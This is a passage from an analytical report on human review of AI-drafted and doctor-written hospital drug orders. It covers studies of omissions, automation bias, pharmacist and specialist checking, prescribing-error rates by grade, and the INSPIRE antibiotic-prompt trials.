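If a reviewer only approves or rejects the listed orders, a is zero. If every reviewer works this way, the harm stays at mM no matter how many of them sign. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. At that rate, a reviewer who rejected every harmful suggestion but added no missing orders would prevent less than a fifth of severe errors.

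Selective referral also misses omitted orders, because its condition applies only to orders that exist. An INR test that nobody ordered has no confidence score, so it can't trigger a referral. A hospital could instead write rules about which orders should be present, such as referring any patient on warfarin to a pharmacist if they start an interacting antibiotic without a repeat INR test. Such rules only catch omissions that somebody has anticipated.

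Research on AI-drafted notes has similar findings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking can therefore work very well on text that is present, but the review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the clinician has to recognize what is missing.

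### Attending physicians who left out good advice

Doctors forget things too, and a language model can remind them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American attending physicians in general fields such as internal and family medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases: two without AI, two using GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two using any resource they liked.

The doctors' plans were better when AI was available, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some doctors who had access to AI did not use it, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctor left out of the plan.

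If the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did alone. The doctors' plans and the model's evidently omitted different things. The scoring method penalizes harmful additions, so the higher score doesn't just reflect longer plans. However, the doctors may have left some things out deliberately or because they considered them too obvious to write down.

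This is nearly the opposite of the problem in Qazi's first trial, where doctors seemed to accept too much of the model's advice. The same doctor could make both mistakes, accepting the model's main diagnosis too readily but skipping the blood test that is ninth on its list.

The best protection against omissions is probably for the doctor to write a plan before seeing the AI's, and then compare the two. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred to AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. But direct order entry saves time because the doctor starts from a draft, so a hospital that asked for an independent plan first would lose much of that saving.

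### Experienced doctors who edited AI plans

AHRQ, the US agency behind PSNet, warns that keeping a human in the loop assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which is not always true. One response is to use more experienced reviewers, as Google researchers did in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Their system, g-AMIE, takes a patient's history by text chat but may not give the patient individual medical advice. It drafts a message to the patient and a note with likely diagnoses and a management plan. A primary care doctor then edits the drafts and decides whether to send the message.

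Actors played the patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (non-doctors who diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision). All followed the same rules and drafted the same kinds of documents.

The 20 reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised other clinicians. They did not know who had written each draft. Nineteen other doctors, also with a median of 12 years' experience, then judged both the original and the edited drafts, and had an answer key that the reviewers did not.

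| Who wrote the draft | Top diagnosis correct | Edits did not improve the diagnoses | Reviewed result rated poor or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 20% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 83.3% | 25% |
| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 80.0% | 35% |

The reviewers' edits worsened g-AMIE's diagnoses in 13 of 60 scenarios (21.7%), improved them in 4 and made no difference in 43. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

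This fits the earlier calculation that a specialist's changes are less often correct when the tool is good. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may be regression to the mean, since a list with a very high rating has little room to improve. Reviewers also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by removing the reasons for its diagnoses, and the judges may have lowered their ratings for some of those cuts.

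The result was less clear for management plans, which are closer to drug orders. The judges found no significant overall improvement after editing, but the decline was smaller than for diagnoses. Edits generally made g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. The reviewers believed that half of g-AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant change.

The reviewers often added an important test or moved the patient to a higher level of care, so experienced doctors can notice omissions, at least when they can rewrite the plan instead of just approving it. The reviewers did not find every omission. By an automated count, g-AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps in the answer key, though that was more than either human group's plans covered.

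The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios (a separate result from the 93.3% in the table). The judges thought the reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that the approved text is good.

The reviewers had some disadvantages that a hospital specialist would not have. They had no training in the task and could not question the patient themselves. In interviews, they said they wanted more ways to escalate a case. g-AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

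More importantly, no group in this experiment followed the review route from start to finish. The experienced doctor was the first clinician to see g-AMIE's drafts, and the early-career doctors wrote theirs without AI. The study shows that experienced reviewers improved human drafts more often than AI drafts, but it does not show what they would add after a junior doctor had already checked an AI draft.

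Whether review saves time also depends on whether the AI replaces the first doctor. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. On a ward, however, the junior doctor has already seen the patient, so a similar review by a specialist would add about 60% of the time of a consultation. Reviewers also needed slightly longer for g-AMIE's drafts than for those written by humans, probably because g-AMIE wrote more.

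### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

A pilot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had two levels of checking, though for summaries rather than orders. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 general medicine admissions. Each had two summaries of the patient's stay, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by a tool in Epic's records system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

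Ten residents edited both versions without knowing which was which. To imitate a busy ward, the researchers gave them ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight attending physicians, who also did not know the source, then compared the edited versions. Two of them rated each pair.

The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. The attending physicians rated the edited AI summaries as more complete, and found no significant difference in overall quality. But they also found more false statements in them:

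| Which edited summary had fewer false statements | Share of 200 ratings |
|---|---|
| The one drafted by doctors | 26% |
| No difference | 64.5% |
| The one drafted by AI | 9.5% |

When the doctors' version was judged better, the difference was usually slight. The attending physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often confused the order of events. Small and colleagues note that newer models can read enough text at once to avoid this.

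Small said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The results are consistent with that but do not prove it. Residents may have edited the AI summaries less because those summaries needed less work. The researchers also did not count the false statements before editing, so the share that residents caught is unknown.

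Whether a second reviewer objects to something may depend quite a lot on who is on duty. The two attending physicians who compared a pair gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the question, though they were usually within one step of each other on a five-step scale.

NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the clinical note it came from, and planned a randomized trial. The links should make false statements easier to find, but a drug left out of the summary, such as warfarin, would have no link. The dermatology study also suggests that a visible source can make people trust a wrong statement more.

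### Pharmacists with a language model

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested hospital pharmacists, the staff a hospital would most likely ask to approve drug orders. Of the six pharmacists, all in Singapore, four had two to five years' experience and two had more than ten. They reviewed one set of invented charts alone and a different set with written advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spending about 12 minutes on each chart. The full set of 40 charts contained 91 prescribing errors, and a typical chart had 13 drug orders.

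A response counted as a catch only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable solution and posed no significant risk to the patient.

| | Pharmacists alone | Pharmacists with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors caught | 46% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | about 44% | 66% |
| Dosage errors | 52% | 43% |
| Share of reported problems that were real | 52% | 57% |

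With only six participants, the overall improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the figures for particular types of error are even less certain.

The first column is still useful as a rare measurement of something like c₂, the specialist's catch rate for errors the treating doctor missed. Ong and colleagues adapted the errors from reports of real mistakes, many of which a pharmacist had found after a doctor prescribed the drug. Pharmacists working alone caught 46%, which is between the 70% and 30% caught by the two specialists in the worked example. Of the 20 errors the treating doctor missed in that example, pharmacists like these would catch about 9 alone and 12 with the model.

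The true rate on a ward may be lower, because the reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, or higher, because pharmacists can phone the doctor and look up more of the patient's record.

About half of the problems the pharmacists reported were not on the expert panel's list. That is roughly one false report per chart, or one for about every 11 sound orders. If the doctor acted on all of them, the false-rejection rate would be about 9%, nearly twice the 5% in the worked example. Some of these reports, though, were probably reasonable suggestions.

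The pharmacists did filter Claude's advice. When the researchers tested Claude alone, 35% of the problems it reported were real, compared with 57% when pharmacists used it. By the same rough calculation, Claude alone made about two false reports per chart, so the pharmacists must have rejected at least half of them.

Dosing was the only category in which the pharmacists did worse with the model than without it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from general sources that did not match local dosing practice. The pharmacists had the hospital's own guidelines to hand while they worked, but still did worse.

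A hospital that gives its pharmacists a language model should therefore choose it carefully. If the same model drafts the order and advises the pharmacist, the review becomes even less independent, and the model may approve its own mistake. Wu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement without people, in which language models reviewed one another's plans. Scores averaged 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed a different company's model than when it reviewed itself. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some teams with a weaker model as final reviewer did worse than the best model working alone.

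## Hospital records of who makes and who catches prescribing errors

Hospital records cover far more orders than the experiments did, all written for real patients, but they include only the errors that a person or a program detected. They can still help a hospital decide whose orders to check and who should check them.

### Error rates by grade

At Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, doctors enter all prescriptions electronically and software checks them. Kalfsvel, Wilkes and colleagues (2025), in *Do junior doctors make more prescribing errors than experienced doctors when prescribing*, studied the 130,538 prescriptions that doctors wrote or changed for inpatients in June 2021. A pharmacist had to check a prescription when the software raised an alert that a pharmacy technician could not resolve under the local protocol. This happened 1,914 times, and the researchers found 430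 errors among those prescriptions.

Consultants made errors in 0.1% of their prescriptions, compared with 0.5% both for doctors in specialty training and for less experienced doctors not in such training. In PSNet's 2023 summary of the study, the dividing line between juniors and consultants is ten years' work experience.

Drug interactions accounted for 16% of the errors by doctors in specialty training (31 errors) and 3% of those by consultants (3 errors), while consultants were more likely to prescribe the same treatment twice. Given the overall error rates, doctors in specialty training made interaction errors very roughly 20 times as often per prescription as consultants, though three errors are a weak basis for comparison. Prescribers at this hospital see interaction alerts too, according to *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, so many of these doctors had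 probably signed despite a warning. A junior doctor about to give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to the woman on warfarin may do the same.

Kalfsvel and colleagues found no significant difference in how severe the errors were. In the checking model, a consultant's order is less likely to be wrong (a lower p), but a wrong one seems to do about as much harm (the same H). A rule that refers orders for especially dangerous drugs should therefore apply to consultants too.

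Two British studies found a much smaller gap between grades. In both, pharmacists looked for errors in all the prescriptions they reviewed on the ward, not just those with an alert. *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009) covered 124,260 orders in England. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* (Ryan, Ross and colleagues, 2014) covered 44,726 in Scotland and also cites the English figure for consultants.

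| Errors per 100 orders | First year (F1) | Second year (F2) | Specialty trainees | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 8.4 | 10.3 | – | 5.9 |
| Scotland, all hospitals | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Scotland, teaching hospitals | 9.4 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Scotland, district general hospitals | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

The newest doctors did not have the highest error rate in either country. In Scotland's district general hospitals they did as well as consultants, though in its teaching hospitals they did slightly worse. The consultants' figures are less certain because consultants wrote only 1,423 of the Scottish prescriptions.

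The British rates are also many times higher than the Dutch rates. Electronic entry prevents some errors, such as illegible handwriting, but the Dutch study also missed errors that did not lead to a pharmacist's check. In Scotland, the most common error was leaving out a drug (29%), and only 1.5% of errors were significant interactions. This fits the earlier concern that a reviewer who only approves orders on the screen will miss many problems.

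### Familiarity with the drug

A consultant with broad medical knowledge may still rarely prescribe a particular drug. Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, using 1.65 million orders by 1,066 residents and senior doctors at Sheba Medical Center in Israel.

They counted an order as an error if a program called MedAware flagged it. MedAware learns from past records which patients usually get each drug, and flags prescriptions that don't fit the pattern. It flagged 0.23% of orders, and the share fell as doctors gained experience with a drug:

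| Doctor's experience with the drug | Orders flagged |
|---|---|
| First 5 prescriptions | 0.37% |
| 6th to 10th | 0.27% |
| After more than 40 | 0.13% |

After adjustment for workload and shifts, the error rate was 2.81 times as high when the doctor had prescribed the drug fewer than six times (95% confidence interval 2.53 to 3.13). The rate was not clearly different for doctors in their first six months of prescribing at the hospital (ratio 0.93, 0.84 to 1.03).

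This does not show that rank is irrelevant. Leviatan and colleagues did not know how long the doctors had practised, so they measured experience from each doctor's first prescription at Sheba. A professor who had just moved from another hospital would count as a beginner.

Familiarity may also matter less than the table suggests. Doctors who often prescribe a drug tend to work on wards where it is routine, so MedAware is less likely to flag their orders. A doctor who rarely prescribes it may have an unusual patient, and MedAware could flag the order even if it is sensible. The researchers put the program's accuracy above 80%, and its maker partly funded the study.

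After adjustment, doctors were 39% more likely to err during busy shifts, a much smaller effect than the 8.2-fold increase given in the abstract. The abstract's figure compares the share of shifts that contained an error, which was 5.19% for busy shifts and 0.63% for the others. But a doctor who writes more prescriptions has more chances to make an error. At the average rate of 0.23% per prescription, a shift with 3 prescriptions would have a 0.7% chance of containing an error, and a shift with 20 would have a 4.5% chance, even if the doctor was just as careful.

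Long hours had a similar effect. Adjusted error rates were 38% higher in a second successive shift and 40% higher in a third, when a doctor may have been working for nearly 26 hours.

Tired doctors and inexperienced ones also seem to make different errors. Dosage problems made up 46% of the errors in a doctor's first five prescriptions of a drug and 30% in later ones. In third shifts, 63% of errors involved a laboratory result, compared with 44% overall. A doctor at the end of a night on call might overlook a result like the woman's INR.

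### Choosing a reviewer who knows the drug

If familiarity matters this much, a hospital should probably choose reviewers by how often they handle the drug. Its order entry system already has that information for doctors. For the woman on warfarin, a pharmacist who adjusts warfarin doses every day would be a better reviewer than a consultant who seldom does, especially if the consultant has been up all night.

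This is an inference, because Leviatan and colleagues measured errors in writing orders, and catching someone else's error is a different task. But it is consistent with the chest X-ray experiments, in which doctors who read more X-rays were better at resisting wrong advice.

*An investigation into prescribing errors made by independent pharmacist prescribers*, a study at one NHS hospital trust, found errors in 0.7% of the items pharmacists prescribed (about seven errors in 1,026 items) and 9.8% of the items doctors prescribed. Pharmacists may have had easier prescriptions to write, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage.

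A hospital could also decide which orders to refer by how familiar the doctor is with the drug. At Sheba, 21% of prescriptions came from doctors who had ordered the drug fewer than six times. At the unadjusted error ratio of 2.57, those prescriptions would contain about 41% of the flagged errors. If the 20 remaining errors in the worked example followed the same pattern, the specialist would see 210 of the 1,000 orders and about 8 of the errors. That is about twice as many errors as a random selection of the same size would include, but half of the 16 assumed in the example.

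Such a rule might not send the example order to a specialist. A junior doctor may have prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for dozens of urinary infections without ever giving it to someone on warfarin. The rule would have to depend on how often the doctor had managed the two drugs together.

### Juniors who follow a senior's mistake

Sending an order to a senior doctor can also introduce errors, because juniors often do what seniors tell them. Lewis, Ashcroft and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the causes of junior doctors' prescribing mistakes*, interviewed 30 British doctors in their first year after graduation about their errors. In more than half of the errors, the doctor had correctly carried out a wrong plan.

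Some of these doctors lacked practical knowledge, such as the right dose. They described poor or absent support from seniors and a fear of seeming incompetent. Others misapplied something they knew, and major causes included following a senior's orders or a faulty routine.

In *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, Alanazi, Tully and Lewis (2019) reanalysed these interviews along with 29 others. One doctor prescribed omeprazole at the wrong infusion rate after following a registrar's incorrect instructions without looking the rate up. A pharmacist found the error. Another doctor guessed a dose of ibuprofen to avoid being seen checking it.

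Reluctance to ask came up only with ordinary drugs, not with high-risk ones such as insulin and anticoagulants. A junior doctor might not call about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because it seems like an ordinary antibiotic, even though it is dangerous for a patient taking warfarin.

This deference is a problem for the review route. If a senior doctor wrongly replaces a sound order, the junior may enter the replacement without challenging it, which increases the harm from false rejections (h in the checking model). A pharmacist could still correct the error, as with the omeprazole, if the hospital keeps the routine pharmacy check after a senior's approval.

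Some juniors also took less care because they expected a check. One interviewee sometimes left out how long an antibiotic course should last, knowing that the pharmacy would ring back. Another guessed how often to give an antifungal drug and called it "a safe error". A doctor quoted in *Factors Influencing Successful Prescribing by Intern Doctors* relied on somebody to check the prescription the next morning, which is how later review works. We cannot tell from the interviews how common this is, but they give examples of the social loafing that could lower the treating doctor's catch rate, c₁.

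### What an intercepted prescription means

Hospitals can count how many prescriptions a check stops much more easily than they can count the errors it misses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, report such counts from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Rule-based software checked every outpatient and emergency prescription in 2024 and flagged 123,914 of them, about 5%. How the doctor had to respond depended on the level of the alert:

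| Alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory block | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

"Intercepted" means that the hospital did not issue the flagged prescription after review. In 86% of these cases the doctor had revised it.

The percentages largely reflect how hard the software made it to continue. A mandatory block is designed to stop nearly every prescription it flags, whether dangerous or sound, so 96.91% is not the share of errors caught. Nobody independently judged which flagged prescriptions were wrong. The blocks and reminders also covered different problems, because the hospital had downgraded alerts about doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug to reminders. Turning those reminders into blocks would raise the interception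 rate even if every prescription was appropriate.

An interception also counts the same whether it prevents a death or a trivial overdose. The nasal spray mometasone accounted for 37% of all interceptions. Tang and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients. Blocking an order can also cause harm by delaying a needed drug, as in the trial by Strom and colleagues.

The nasal spray also shows how the records can miss an error. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray in each nostril. The ordering system filled in a default of two per nostril, but the checking software treated this as two in total, so it flagged only two to four of these prescriptions a month until pharmacists noticed the mismatch and changed the rule in April. In May it flagged 3,022. If doctors prescribed the spray the same way all year, thousands of overdoses passed the check between January and March, when the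 records showed almost none.

The hospital's interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, mostly because the software started flagging an error that doctors readily corrected. If an AI tool fills in a wrong dose and the checking software also misreads it, the error could go unnoticed.

Pharmacists received only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, or about 1%. If they did not respond within 30 seconds, the software let the prescription through, which happened 295 times. They approved 80% of the 1,089 they dealt with in time. Doctors could overrule a pharmacist by giving a reason, and did so in 60 of 220 cases.

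The hospital intercepted 25% of the prescriptions that timed out but only 16% of those that pharmacists handled in time. The most likely explanation is that doctors withdrew or changed some prescriptions for other reasons. In any case, the interception rate does not measure what the pharmacists contributed.

### Specialised and substitute pharmacists

Erasmus MC assigns a pharmacist to each ward who knows its patients, drugs and staff. When that pharmacist is away, a substitute with more general knowledge takes over. Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues compared the two in *Resolution of electronic prescribing errors after intervention from a specialized hospital pharmacist*, using prescriptions from June 2021, the same month covered by the study of junior doctors and consultants.

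| Who handled the error | Errors | Resolved within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised pharmacist | 178 | 94.4% |
| Substitute pharmacist | 172 | 91.9% |
| No pharmacist | 67 | 98.5% |

The published p-value, 0.145, seems to come from comparing all three rows. A standard test comparing only the specialist and substitute pharmacists gives about 0.35. The difference between these two groups could range from about 3 points in the substitutes' favour to 8 points in the specialists' favour.

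Wilkes and colleagues measured how often staff fixed errors for which the software had already raised an alert. Their comparison leaves out problems with no alert, and noticing those may be a specialised pharmacist's main advantage. The results therefore do not show that a hospital can do without specialists to review orders.

The result is still useful for a hospital that attaches a specific warning to the orders it sends to specialists. A general pharmacist who reads in the referral that the patient takes warfarin and that the antibiotic will raise her INR can probably get the order changed about as well as a specialist can. Timing may matter more. According to *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* (2025), the journal version of the study, staff resolved fewer errors at weekends and for patients over 80.

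### Automated and pharmacist review at the Mayo Clinic

Software could take over some of a reviewer's work by approving simple orders. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues tested this at the Mayo Clinic's US hospitals in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*. Pharmacists wrote rules for ten common drugs, including paracetamol, laxatives and potassium chloride. The software used these rules to check doses, allergies, laboratory results and interactions for 13,404 orders, while pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual without seeing its decisions.

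| | Software passed | Software did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order as written | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Order changed, rejected or cancelled | 105 | 166 |

If the hospital had used the software for selective referral, pharmacists would have reviewed only 44% of the orders. That 44% included 61% of the orders in the bottom row, so the rules were only moderately better than random selection.

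The researchers, however, found no significant safety concerns among the 105 orders that the software passed. The most common change, made 51 times, was to the timing of doses. In 19 cases the software and the pharmacist had both spotted a duplicate but kept different copies, and in 14 the doctor had cancelled the order before the pharmacist finished. Six changes lowered a dose of paracetamol from 1,000 to 650 mg, although the rules allowed either. Five involved a laboratory value, mostly because the pharmacist had looked at an old or unconfirmed heart-rhythm measurement.

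This is encouraging for direct order entry, but only for simple drugs. The test did not include warfarin or any antibiotic, and the software could not catch mistakes its rules did not cover.

Ojha and colleagues treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, so an error that the pharmacist missed counted as a sound order. The pharmacists probably missed some errors, because they spent a median of 10 seconds on each order, and 4 seconds or less on a quarter of them. Some may already have known the patient, but 4 seconds is hardly enough to open a chart and look for an interaction. Scoring a drug recommender by its agreement with past prescriptions has the same weakness.

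Under this kind of review, a hospital may formally require a second approval but gain little from it. The Joint Commission, the US accreditor, requires a pharmacist to review nearly all orders, according to its *Medication Dispensing*. Letting software handle the simplest orders would give pharmacists more time for the rest, and Ojha and colleagues estimate that it would save about 29 hours a week.

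### Errors and patients that the records leave out

Dornan and colleagues report that pharmacists intercepted almost all errors before they could affect patients. But the pharmacists also collected the data, so the study left out any error they missed. In the simulation by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists working alone caught 46% of the errors. If the English pharmacists in Dornan's study did no better, the true error rate would be about 19% rather than the reported 8.9%.

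Missed errors can also distort comparisons between grades of doctor. Suppose juniors and consultants both make errors in 10% of their orders, but pharmacists check juniors' orders more closely and find 80% of their errors and 60% of the consultants'. The recorded error rates would then be 8% and 6%, a gap close to the one in Scotland.

Doctors of different grades also do different work. In Scotland, 57% of errors arose when patients were admitted, so doctors who write more admission orders will look worse. The error rate was 82% higher in teaching hospitals than in district general hospitals, even after adjustment for ward type, patient turnover and number of medicines. Consultants wrote 3% of the prescriptions in Scotland, but the published figures for Erasmus MC imply that consultants there wrote roughly half. Many of those may have been routine, which would help explain their low error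 rate. Consultants elsewhere may write only the prescriptions that juniors find too difficult.

None of these studies tested doctors confirming AI-drafted orders, which is their biggest limitation for a hospital with an AI tool. The error rate of doctors who write their own orders doesn't measure w, the share of the tool's suggestions that are wrong, or c₁, the share of those wrong suggestions that the doctor catches. A consultant who rarely makes prescribing errors could still be poor at noticing them in a draft.

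To measure both, a hospital would have to save each AI draft alongside the order the doctor signed, and ask pharmacists to check a random sample without knowing which orders had raised an alert. If 2% of signed orders were wrong, as in the worked example, a sample of 500 would contain about 10 errors. That would give a rough estimate of how many errors remain in signed orders, but the hospital would need a much larger sample to tell whether juniors miss more than consultants do.

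## Hospital trials of advice at order entry and of specialist approval

Hospital records show errors under existing workflows. To measure the effect of software advice or required specialist approval, researchers need to change the workflow for some hospitals, teams or doctors but not others. The largest such trials gave advice directly to the prescriber, as in the direct route. Smaller studies tested blocking an order, requiring approval before prescribing, and reviewing prescriptions afterwards.

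### How the INSPIRE prompts worked

Doctors who admit a patient with an infection rarely know which bacterium is causing it, because cultures take days. Many start with a broad antibiotic ("extended-spectrum" in the trials), which also works against resistant bacteria. Most patients would do well on a narrower drug, and even a short course of a broad one raises the risk of later resistant infections and of *Clostridioides difficile*, a dangerous gut infection.

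The four INSPIRE trials tested whether a prompt in the order entry system could change that first choice. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024), describe how it worked at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the US:

1. The doctor orders a broad antibiotic in the first three days of the stay and enters the reason, such as pneumonia.
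2. The software estimates the patient's risk of infection with the bacteria that make this drug necessary. For vancomycin, that is MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. For cefepime, it is *Pseudomonas*.
3. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a narrower drug, and one click replaces the order with ceftriaxone.
4. The doctor accepts the change or overrides the prompt and orders the broad drug.

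The estimate came from decision trees, which sort past patients into groups using a series of simple questions. The researchers built the pneumonia version from the records of 199,903 patients, with more than 50 variables such as earlier resistant infections, recent antibiotics and how common resistant bacteria were at each hospital.

The software could use only HCA's own data, so it might rate a patient as low-risk even if another hospital had found a resistant infection. The unrecorded warfarin is an example of the same weakness. In the skin infection trial, doctors had to give a reason for overriding the prompt. The options listed in Gohil (2024) include a positive culture from an outside hospital, allergy, a need for intensive care, neutropenia (a severe shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells) and "other".

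An expert panel chose the 10% threshold. If the panel weighed only the harm of leaving a resistant infection uncovered against the harm of giving a broad antibiotic needlessly, it would have judged the first nine times as bad as the second (0.9/0.1). Gohil and colleagues think a higher threshold might also have been safe.

The prompt responded to an order the doctor had already begun, so, as in the sepsis simulation, the doctor could compare the advice with their own choice. The design also limited the software to correcting one kind of mistake. No prompt appeared if a doctor ordered ceftriaxone for a patient with a 30% risk of resistant infection.

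### Fewer broad antibiotics

In the pneumonia trial, researchers randomly assigned 59 hospitals to the prompts or to routine efforts to limit antibiotics. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* reports a second trial that the same researchers ran in those hospitals at the same time. Each trial had an 18-month baseline and a 15-month test period.

Two later trials, *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (both 2025), shared 92 hospitals and compared 2023 with 2019. None of the trials included patients who went to intensive care in the first two days.

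The main outcome was days of therapy in the first three days, with each broad antibiotic counted separately, so two drugs for three days make six. The researchers compared the change in the prompt hospitals with the change in the others. For pneumonia, days of therapy per 1,000 patient days fell from 613.9 to 428.5 with the prompts and from 633.0 to 615.2 without them:

(428.5 / 613.9) / (615.2 / 633.0) ≈ 0.72

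That is a reduction of 28%. The other trials also found clear reductions:

| Infection | Patients | Reduction in broad-antibiotic days (95% CI) | Patients given any broad antibiotic, prompt hospitals | Patients given any broad antibiotic, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 28% (22 to 34) | 50.0% → 38.1% | 51.5% → 50.1% |
| Urinary | 127,403 | 17% (11 to 23) | 37.3% → 33.5% | 40.9% → 42.6% |
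| Abdominal | 198,480 | 35% (29 to 40) | 47.8% → 37.6% | 48.2% → 50.5% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 118,562 | 28% (21 to 33) | 55.4% → 43.0% | 57.0% → 56.0% |

A later analysis of all four trials found that use of broad-spectrum antibiotics stayed lower throughout the hospital stay, according to *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

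These trials are much better evidence than the simulations, because doctors were treating real patients and the researchers assigned hospitals at random. But hospitals volunteered, and 79 of the 138 eligible hospitals declined to join the first two trials. Those that joined may have been keener than most to reduce antibiotic use.

### Most doctors overrode the prompt

Doctors usually kept their original order when the prompt appeared. In the pneumonia trial, they switched to a narrower antibiotic for 591 of the 4,718 patients whose orders triggered the prompt (12.5%). In the urinary trial, they switched for 267 of 2,592 (10.3%).

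Most of the reduction came from doctors not ordering a broad drug in the first place. In the test period, doctors in the prompt hospitals first chose a broad drug for 26.1% of pneumonia patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. The 591 switches amount to another 2.6 points, about a fifth of the combined difference.

Doctors may have changed their first choice because earlier prompts taught them that resistant infections were rare, or because they wanted to avoid the prompt. The extra teaching, visits from the researchers and reports on each clinician's prescribing that the prompt hospitals received may also have contributed. The experiments on shared monitoring suggest that individual feedback can make people more careful even without new software.

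Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of the education and feedback. Prescribing changed within three months, faster than education usually works, so they think the prompt mattered a lot. That is plausible, but a hospital that installed only the prompt might get a smaller reduction.

Doctors could also have avoided the prompt by entering a different reason for the antibiotic. The trials counted patients by their discharge diagnosis, so doing this would not have removed anyone from the results. It also seems to have been uncommon for pneumonia, since doctors entered pneumonia as the reason for about 80% of the pneumonia patients in both groups.

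The high override rate is almost the opposite of automation bias. The software classified more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low-risk, and fewer than 2% of those patients later had a culture that grew resistant bacteria. Most of the advice doctors rejected was therefore probably sound, though they may have had information about particular patients that the software lacked.

The timing of the advice may explain part of this. The INSPIRE doctors had already chosen a drug when they saw the prompt, so keeping their choice took little effort, whereas in the direct route it is easier to keep the AI's draft. A hospital that changed from prompts to drafts should expect doctors to accept more suggestions, both good and bad.

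The software also seldom had to tell patients apart, since recommending the narrow drug to everyone with pneumonia would have produced the same advice for more than 96% of them. INSPIRE shows that software can help correct a widespread habit, but it is weaker evidence about tools that must choose the right drug from many.

### Intensive care transfers and length of stay

To check whether narrower antibiotics harmed patients, the researchers compared transfers to intensive care and length of stay. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events happen in two groups. A ratio above 1 in the first column means more or earlier transfers with the prompts, and a ratio below 1 in the second column means slower discharge.

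| Infection | Transfer to intensive care | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01) |
| Urinary | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.12) | 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01) |
| Abdominal (90% intervals) | 1.10 (0.99 to 1.23) | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.06) |
| Skin and soft tissue | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.31) | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04) |

The skin figures come from CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections*.

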